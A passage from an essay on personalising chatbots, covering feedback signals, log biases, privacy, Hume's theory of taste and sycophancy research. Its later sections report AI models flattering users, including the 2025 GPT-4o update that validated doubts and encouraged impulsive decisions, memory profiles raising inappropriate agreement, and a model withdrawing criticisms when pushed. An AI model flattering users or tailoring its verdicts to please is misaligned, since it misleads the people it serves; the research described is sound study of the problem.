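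Liu and colleagues' results for LMSYS show a similar pattern. Their reward model scored the answer written with the complaint above the one written without it 19% of the time when the complaint was left out of the reward model's input, and 48% of the time when it was included. Feedback therefore seems useless partly because of how researchers score the answers. But 48% is still no better than chance, so leaving out the complaint can't be the whole explanation.

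Don-Yehiya and colleagues' evidence is also weaker for taste than for errors. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each revision had fixed the problem, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher (0.81) in an experiment where they planted mistakes in answers to technical questions. When they planted mistakes in creative writing, about 41% of the changes they checked hadn't made the answer invalid, so they left creative writing out of the main results.

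Before running the experiment on real complaints, the researchers had a language model remove any that shouldn't change the answer for every future user, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. The filter passed 47.9% of the feedback, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86% of them. A developer who wants to learn individual tastes would start with the removed feedback, though some of it was probably too vague to act on.

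### Words compared with clicks

Film and shopping websites have faced a version of this problem for decades. Their standard method is collaborative filtering, which matches people who have clicked on or rated the same things, on the assumption that they will keep agreeing. It works without any information about why people liked something, but it needs a record of each person's behaviour.

In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared three ways of representing a user: the items the user had interacted with, a free-form text profile of the user's preferences, and a table of features that a language model had extracted from the profile. Predictions based on text were much better than collaborative filtering for users with little history and remained competitive as histories grew. The table kept most of the text's predictive value, and combining all three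 representations worked best.

Cruz and colleagues think that people form preferences about the features of things rather than about the things themselves. If the bride clicks on a film, the developer can't tell whether she likes the director, the lead actor or films set in Rome. But if she writes that she will watch anything set in Rome, the developer can apply that to a film nobody has seen yet. This is especially useful for a chatbot, which usually writes a new answer for each user, so there are no clicks from other people on that answer.

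It is less clear how much text adds once a website has plenty of behavioural data. *How Much Do Reviews Really Contribute* (2026) calls this unresolved for well-tuned collaborative models. This fits with the earlier *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023), which limits its claim that language models are competitive to cases where a system knows little about the user.

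These results strengthen the case for collecting more of people's own words and weaken the case for collecting more clicks. Clicks also have known distortions. Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva, in a paper listed in RecSys' *Accepted Contributions* (2026), note that items near the top of a page get more clicks regardless of their relevance. If a chatbot always listed its comic toast first, its click data would overstate how much people like comic toasts.

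How long people watch something is also hard to interpret. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two short videos a viewer had watched longer. Models that knew nothing about the viewer were right 53.6% to 56.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. This may be because viewers' tastes differ a great deal, or because the text descriptions of the videos left out whatever kept people watching.

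People can also tell a system things about themselves that are hard for it to infer. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people predicted their own film ratings better than recommenders did, even though the recommenders were trained on about 33 million ratings and used every rating the person had entered before guessing. However, people were guessing about particular films, which is easier than describing their taste in general.

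Real feedback in words is scarce enough that researchers sometimes generate it. Google Research's *REGEN* adds corrections written by a Gemini model, such as "I'd prefer a black one", to a large set of Amazon reviews. These can teach a system to respond to a correction, but they can't show which colour any real shopper wanted.

### Whose words are in the logs

Developers can learn more easily from users who complain than from users who are satisfied, which can distort their picture of what users want. Suppose 100 people get the same sentimental toast and 90 of them like it. If 2% of the satisfied users and half of the dissatisfied ones comment, the developer can expect 1.8 favourable comments and 5 complaints. About 74% of the comments would be negative even though 90% of the users liked the toast.

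Heavy users also have too much influence, because someone who asks for 200 drafts adds as much to the log as 100 people who ask for two each. A developer can limit how much data it takes from each person, and Jin and colleagues' comparison of data from 1,268 users with data from ten suggests that spreading the data more widely helps. Reweighting can also reduce heavy users' influence, but it can't reveal the tastes of people who never comment.

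Jin and colleagues' test has the same bias. They kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, so their results don't show how well the method would serve the bride on her second visit. Their users had also agreed to share their chats in return for free access, and people with more private requests may have refused.

Preferences inferred from conversations can also reflect what people use a chatbot for rather than their taste. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users. It classified 84.5% as preferring a serious, formal tone and 4.9% as preferring a casual, humorous one, but many in the first group may have been using the chatbot for work. The inferred preferences on length were more evenly divided, with 49.9% of users preferring full answers and 36.0% short ones.

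One account can also mix several people or purposes. If a couple shares an account and one of them likes bullet points while the other dislikes them, the record may look like one person who doesn't care. One person's preferences can also vary. Jin and colleagues noticed users who wanted step-by-step reasoning in maths but quick takeaways in everyday advice, and others whose needs changed over time. Their system updates each persona as new conversations arrive, but they didn't test whether it could separate two people on one account.

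### Privacy and consent

Conversations reveal much more personal information than ratings do. The best man's request might mention the groom's name, the wedding date, a death in the family and an embarrassing story. Removing the names may not protect anyone, because the remaining details can still identify a person. If a conversation contains four unrelated details, each true of one person in 100, only about one person in 100 million would match all four.

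A developer could make people harder to identify by unlinking each user's conversations, but those links make the data useful for learning individual tastes. Storing a short persona instead of the full history would expose less text, though a persona can still record someone's religion or illness. The best man also can't consent on behalf of his brother, who is the subject of much of what he types.

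*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) points out that platforms personalise using only behaviour on their own services. It proposes that an AI agent under the user's control should draw on information from several platforms. The bride could then decide which records the agent may read. But the agent would hold more information about her than any single company does now, so a leak could do more harm.

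Researchers studying how models can learn from chat logs have not tested a solution to the privacy problem. Liu and colleagues mention privacy leakage as a concern and ask others to use their method only for research. Jin and colleagues list privacy-preserving personalisation as future work.

### What happens when developers pay

A developer could avoid some of these problems by paying volunteers to share their conversations and explain their choices. But in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on pay alone can make the data worse. They cite a 1973 experiment by Mark Lepper and colleagues with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who had drawn for a promised reward later spent less of their free time drawing than children who got no reward or a surprise one. Judges also rated the drawings made for the promised reward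 slightly lower than the other children's.

Santy and colleagues think the same thing can happen in paid data collection. Contributors start to work for speed, and some have a language model do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues seem to have run into this problem, and they set aside their paid participants' metaphors because of it. Santy and colleagues point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where people contribute without pay because they enjoy it or value the company. They suggest that developers collect data through games and other activities that people would choose to do anyway.

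Their paper is a position paper, and drawings by preschool children are only indirect evidence about adults' opinions of chatbot answers. WildChat rewarded its contributors with free access, but they still had their own reasons for asking each question. A developer could test the effect of money directly by asking volunteers to explain their choices, paying a random half of them, and checking which group's explanations better predict what its members choose a month later.

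## Whether a person's choices show good taste or only what pleases

A developer who could predict every choice the bride makes would still have to decide whether to give her what she chooses. Suppose she has written a poem, her first since school, to read at the wedding. The third verse repeats the first in slightly different words. She asks a chatbot for feedback, gets two replies and picks the first, which calls the poem deeply moving and advises her not to change a word. The second praises the opening image, points out the repetition and suggests cutting the third verse.

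### Four things her choice might show

Her choice of the reply that praised her poem is good evidence that the praise pleased her, but weaker evidence of what she would endorse on reflection. If she reads the poem to her sister a week later and notices the repetition, she may wish she had picked the other reply. But she may have known all along that the poem was weak and wanted encouragement rather than editing.

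People can endorse things that harm them, so what is good for her is a separate question. Three weeks before the wedding, she would have time to use the criticism to fix the poem, but ten minutes before the ceremony it would only make her nervous.

Her choice might also show which reply is better criticism. The first reply is poor criticism even if the guests love the poem, because it leaves out a fault that a careful reader would mention. But her choice is evidence of which reply is better criticism only if she can tell good criticism from bad, and a novice often can't.

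Repeating the comparison doesn't show whether a person has good taste. If she picks the flattering reply in June and again in July, the developer learns only that her preference is stable. In its HUMAINE report, Prolific similarly distinguishes a preference, which is a choice that developers can count and average, from good taste, which is the ability to recognise that an answer is good rather than merely liked.

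### Hume's case for critics

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume pointed out that nobody consistently believes all tastes are equal. People treat them as equal mainly when the works are close in merit. Someone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain. Hume was answering the view that a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so neither reader is mistaken if a poem delights one and bores the other. That view would make personalisation look obviously right.

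Hume argued that some works are naturally fitted to please people, but that many things can get in the way. A man with a fever can't judge flavours, and a hurried reader can't judge a poem. Some people also notice more than others, which Hume illustrated with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and both say it is good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather strap.

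Hume proposed the joint verdict of good critics as the standard of taste. Such critics have good sense and delicate perception, and they have practised judging art, compared many works and put aside their prejudices. Practice matters partly because some showy kinds of beauty please at first and then become tiresome.

Good critics can disagree. Hume thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being at fault. He also thought a critic should judge a speech from its intended audience's point of view, which for a wedding toast means the guests'. So Hume's theory leaves room for personalisation. The bride can prefer a tender poem to a witty one without showing bad taste. But if she likes the third verse only because she hasn't noticed that it repeats the first, practice at reading poetry might change her mind.

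Many philosophers have objected that choosing the critics already requires taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes two versions of this objection. The older version is that Hume argues in a circle, because the best works are those that good critics admire, and good critics are those who admire the best works. Hume can escape the circle by choosing critics for qualities such as practice and perception. The second version, which follows Peter Kivy's 1967 work, is that someone must then judge whether a critic's perception is delicate enough, and someone else must judge that person.

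Hume replied that whether a critic has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can settle with evidence. He is partly right, because a developer could plant a repeated verse in a poem, like the key in the cask, and see which readers notice it. But noticing the repetition doesn't show whether it is a fault or a refrain, just as detecting iron in wine doesn't show that iron spoils it. The reader still has to decide that, so the developer is relying on somebody's taste again.

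### Crowds, experts or the user

The dispute about training data is largely about whose taste to rely on. The blogger Nostalgebraist found that stories by a model called R1 were full of flashy phrases that impress at a glance. In one example of the style, a character's laughter pools on the floorboards like amber. Scott Alexander, who cites this finding on his blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the style is common in AI fiction because models were probably trained on ratings from people with little experience of judging fiction, and learned a few easy tricks that impress such readers.

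That is a plausible guess about how the companies trained their models, but exposure may matter more than expertise. Alexander himself says that one of these phrases can be harmless and that they grate when they appear every three sentences. Someone who compares two stories once can't object that a trick is overused. The same reader might reject it by the tenth story, and a developer could discover this by following that reader over time, without hiring a critic.

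Ordinary readers don't reliably choose literature over AI writing. In *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, Kyle Chayka cites a New York Times poll in which nearly half of participants preferred AI-written passages to passages from well-known books. Chayka suggests that the internet may have damaged people's ability to exercise taste. But a short passage leaves out much of what makes a novel good, and readers who saw no difference in quality would also split about evenly.

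Celine Nguyen (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, reports that technology executives now see taste as the skill AI can't replace. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told her that this is mistaken, because language models already learn from literary criticism and from people's ratings of answers. Nguyen also notes that nineteenth-century Britain treated taste as teachable. After an 1835 motion in Parliament, a committee investigated how to improve British taste so that manufacturers could compete with the French, and its report led to public design schools and museums.

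If taste can be taught, the bride's choices show her taste at only one stage of learning. A chatbot that closely fits those choices might keep her at that stage, a risk Gârbacea also concedes. Individual-level data can help if it covers enough time to show that her taste is changing, which a profile built from her first few choices can't do.

Some practitioners want to rely on experts instead. In *Ending AI Slop*, Thais Castello Branco (2026) says her company, Taste Labs, works with more than a thousand experts in different media and styles. She would first separate the parts of a task that a computer can check, such as whether a web page uses a company's colours, from those that need human judgement. Experts would then explain exactly what is good or bad and where. If two experts disagree about whether a heading is aligned, someone should look for an error, but if they disagree about style,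 the developer should keep both judgements and record whose they are.

This proposal combines expert judgement with individual-level data by preserving differences between experts instead of averaging them. It would suit the bride's poem, because an expert's note that the third verse repeats the first is more useful than a low score. But Taste Labs sells its services to AI companies, and Castello Branco gave no figures showing that its data produces better models. She acknowledged that work with leading AI companies doesn't always show what effect a particular batch of data had.

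Experts wouldn't have to judge everything. In rough notes on training for subjective tasks, anruigu (2026) imagines one model writing memes and another judging them. Without human input, the two might settle on random absurdity, which is easy to produce and score consistently but which people don't find funny. To prevent this, anruigu suggests periodically retraining the system on new examples of what people find funny, especially when the system is uncertain. The proposal is untested, and the developer would still have to decide which people to ask.

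Prolific trusts crowds more, because its voters rewarded substance more than flattery. But to produce its adjusted ranking of models, which it calls a "taste board", it had to decide in advance that flattery, length and unfounded confidence aren't signs of a good answer, so the objection to Hume's critics applies here too. Few people would defend flattery, but confidence is a harder case. HUMAINE's voters slightly disfavoured answers whose confidence better matched the evidence. That preference is worrying in medical advice but reasonable for a wedding toast, where hedging every compliment would make the speech worse.

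### Whether people reward longer answers

Answer length is a useful test of whether people reward surface qualities. Prolific found no advantage for longer answers in HUMAINE, but that average could hide real preferences about length.

HUMAINE's participants talked freely with models from many companies. Those models' answers can differ in length, tone and completeness at once, so people who choose the longer answer may be choosing it for something other than its length. Prolific tried to separate some of these effects by adjusting for each model's general strength and scoring completeness separately from length. It concluded that people prefer long answers when they are complete, but prefer the alternative when they are padded.

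Whether people prefer longer answers also depends on the range of lengths they compare. If they like answers of about 200 words best, they will prefer a 120-word answer to a 60-word one, but also a 300-word answer to a 500-word one. HUMAINE's average therefore might not hold for much shorter answers. In PRISM, for example, the researchers told models to stay within 50 words, a limit at which a few more words could easily add something useful.

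Opposite tastes can also cancel out in an average. HUMAINE's participants praised some models for being thorough and criticised the same models for writing "walls of text". If half the people chose the longer answer 60% of the time and the other half chose it 40% of the time, length would have no effect on average. A developer could test for opposite tastes by showing each person short and long versions of the same content several times.

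### Whether a model that pleases everyone has taste

An essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argues that personalisation and good taste are incompatible. On this view, taste is mainly about what someone rejects, and a person with good taste doesn't change a verdict to please anyone. A model that tells one user it prefers spring and another that it prefers autumn therefore likes neither. The essay claims that AI companies can't fix this because a chatbot with strict standards would offend their customers.

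For example, the writer describes showing the essay to a model called Fable 5.2, which listed five flaws, then withdrew them all when the writer objected. We can't tell from this whether the model gave in or the flaws weren't real. A reader replied that the essay had accidentally explained how to give AI taste, by letting it be opinionated. The writer concedes that the obstacle is commercial rather than technical.

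The argument also fails to distinguish between adapting what a model writes and adapting its judgments. A good speechwriter can write a rude toast for one client and a sincere one for another without showing worse taste. But if the speechwriter tells a poem's author that it is brilliant and tells everyone else that it is dull, the praise is worthless as criticism. The essay makes a good case against adapting judgments to the person who asks, but a weaker one against adapting what the model writes.

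### When approval becomes the target

Training can greatly amplify a slight preference for flattery. In HUMAINE, a reply that was one standard deviation more flattering won 53% of otherwise even comparisons after Prolific adjusted for model strength, and about 57% in the raw votes. Suppose a model initially writes a flattering reply and a plain one equally often. Under the standard training formula with a penalty of 0.1, it would write the flattering reply about 76% of the time if trained on the adjusted preference, and about 95% if trained on the raw one.

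OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty update that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

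The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. An earlier OpenAI statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

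Before release, OpenAI tested the model's safety and its skills in areas such as maths, coding and chat, and tried it out on a small number of users. The automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data and later called that decision wrong. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

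This is good evidence that what pleases users now can differ from what is good for them, but weaker evidence that experts should overrule users, because the testers hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. The ratings came from users in general, so the failure came from rewarding approval and didn't depend on personalising the model.

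In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined whether people's votes generally reward agreement. They used a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user. People chose the higher-scoring answer more often than the lower-scoring one, by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset of votes by paid workers, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment.

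Much of this agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. Cases in which the user made an invalid claim about morals or other people are more revealing. In those cases, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, so crowds don't all reward flattery to the same degree. The datasets differ in their questions, answers and instructions as well as their people, so we can't tell which of these made Community Alignment's annotators less receptive to flattery.

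Using a language model as the judge instead of people doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and had a model write a scoring guide for each. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting people, even on factual errors. A small model trained to follow the 20 guides agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the guides favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, and guides for randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

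### When the chatbot remembers the user

Personalisation could make flattery worse by giving the model information about what the user wants to hear. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory sometimes contributed to sycophancy, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers have since found a broad effect in many models.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 US college students, about 90 requests per person. They gave these records to five models and asked for personal advice. They measured sycophancy with an adapted test of whether a model's response points out when the user has behaved badly. A short memory profile of the user increased sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either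 a profile or the full conversations.

Knowledge of the user can't explain the whole effect. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic even after invented conversations that had nothing to do with the user. In a separate test on political explanations, two models reflected participants' views more closely only when they could infer them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to get a model to agree with a particular invented person. The next table shows how much the rate of inappropriate agreement changed when other text came before the message.

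| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| That person's one-paragraph profile | +7.0 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation in character | +3.5 points |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| A long conversation in character, without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| A long technical conversation only | −1.5 points |

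All 14 models agreed more when they saw the person's own profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile made little difference, so the increase depends on the profile matching the person. The small increase for some models suggests that developers can avoid most of the effect, at least on this test. The messages were designed to provoke sycophancy and the people were invented, so the figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

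The way a system stores memories also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that read a user's past chats with models that used a separate memory system, in conversations where the user held a mistaken belief. The memory systems made sycophancy worse, and the step that extracts facts to remember was a substantial cause. This may be because a short note can record the user's belief but leave out the chatbot's correction.

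### Which safeguards researchers have tested

A developer could ask the bride to rate the two replies again after the wedding. Her new ratings would be closer to what she endorses on reflection, especially if she saw both replies again. But she might still prefer the praise, and her answer would also depend on how the guests reacted. Satisfied or unhappy users might also be more likely to respond than indifferent ones. OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for the GPT-4o failure, but its account doesn't include a trial of delayed ratings.

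Asking raters for their reasons could separate "this was kind" from "this helped me fix the poem", though someone who enjoyed the praise may sincerely say that it was helpful. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments, users' complaints helped models repair their answers, but a rater's past reasoning barely helped Prolific predict that person's next choice. Neither result shows whether a model trained on reasons would flatter people less.

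Limiting what a developer personalises has the most direct evidence. In Tang and colleagues' study, removing a user's summary from the prompt restored most of the model's general accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding profiles when a user needs correction, but they didn't test a system that decides when to do so. If such a system identified 80% of those cases and the profile had its usual effect in the rest, the average increase in inappropriate agreement would fall from 7.0 points to 1.4. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) is one way to check such systems, as it tests whether a model uses, limits, updates or ignores a memory when it should.

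The bride's poem is a hard case for Gârbacea's proposal to personalise style and tone but not facts, because the poem's quality isn't simply a fact and a warm enough tone can hide a criticism. A more workable rule would let her profile affect how gently the chatbot words its criticism and what kind of poem it helps her write, but not which faults it mentions. A developer could test this by submitting the same poem with twenty different profiles, then asking readers who haven't seen the profiles to list the faults each reply identifies. If the repeated verse disappears from the lists for users who like praise, the chatbot is personalising its verdict as well as its tone.
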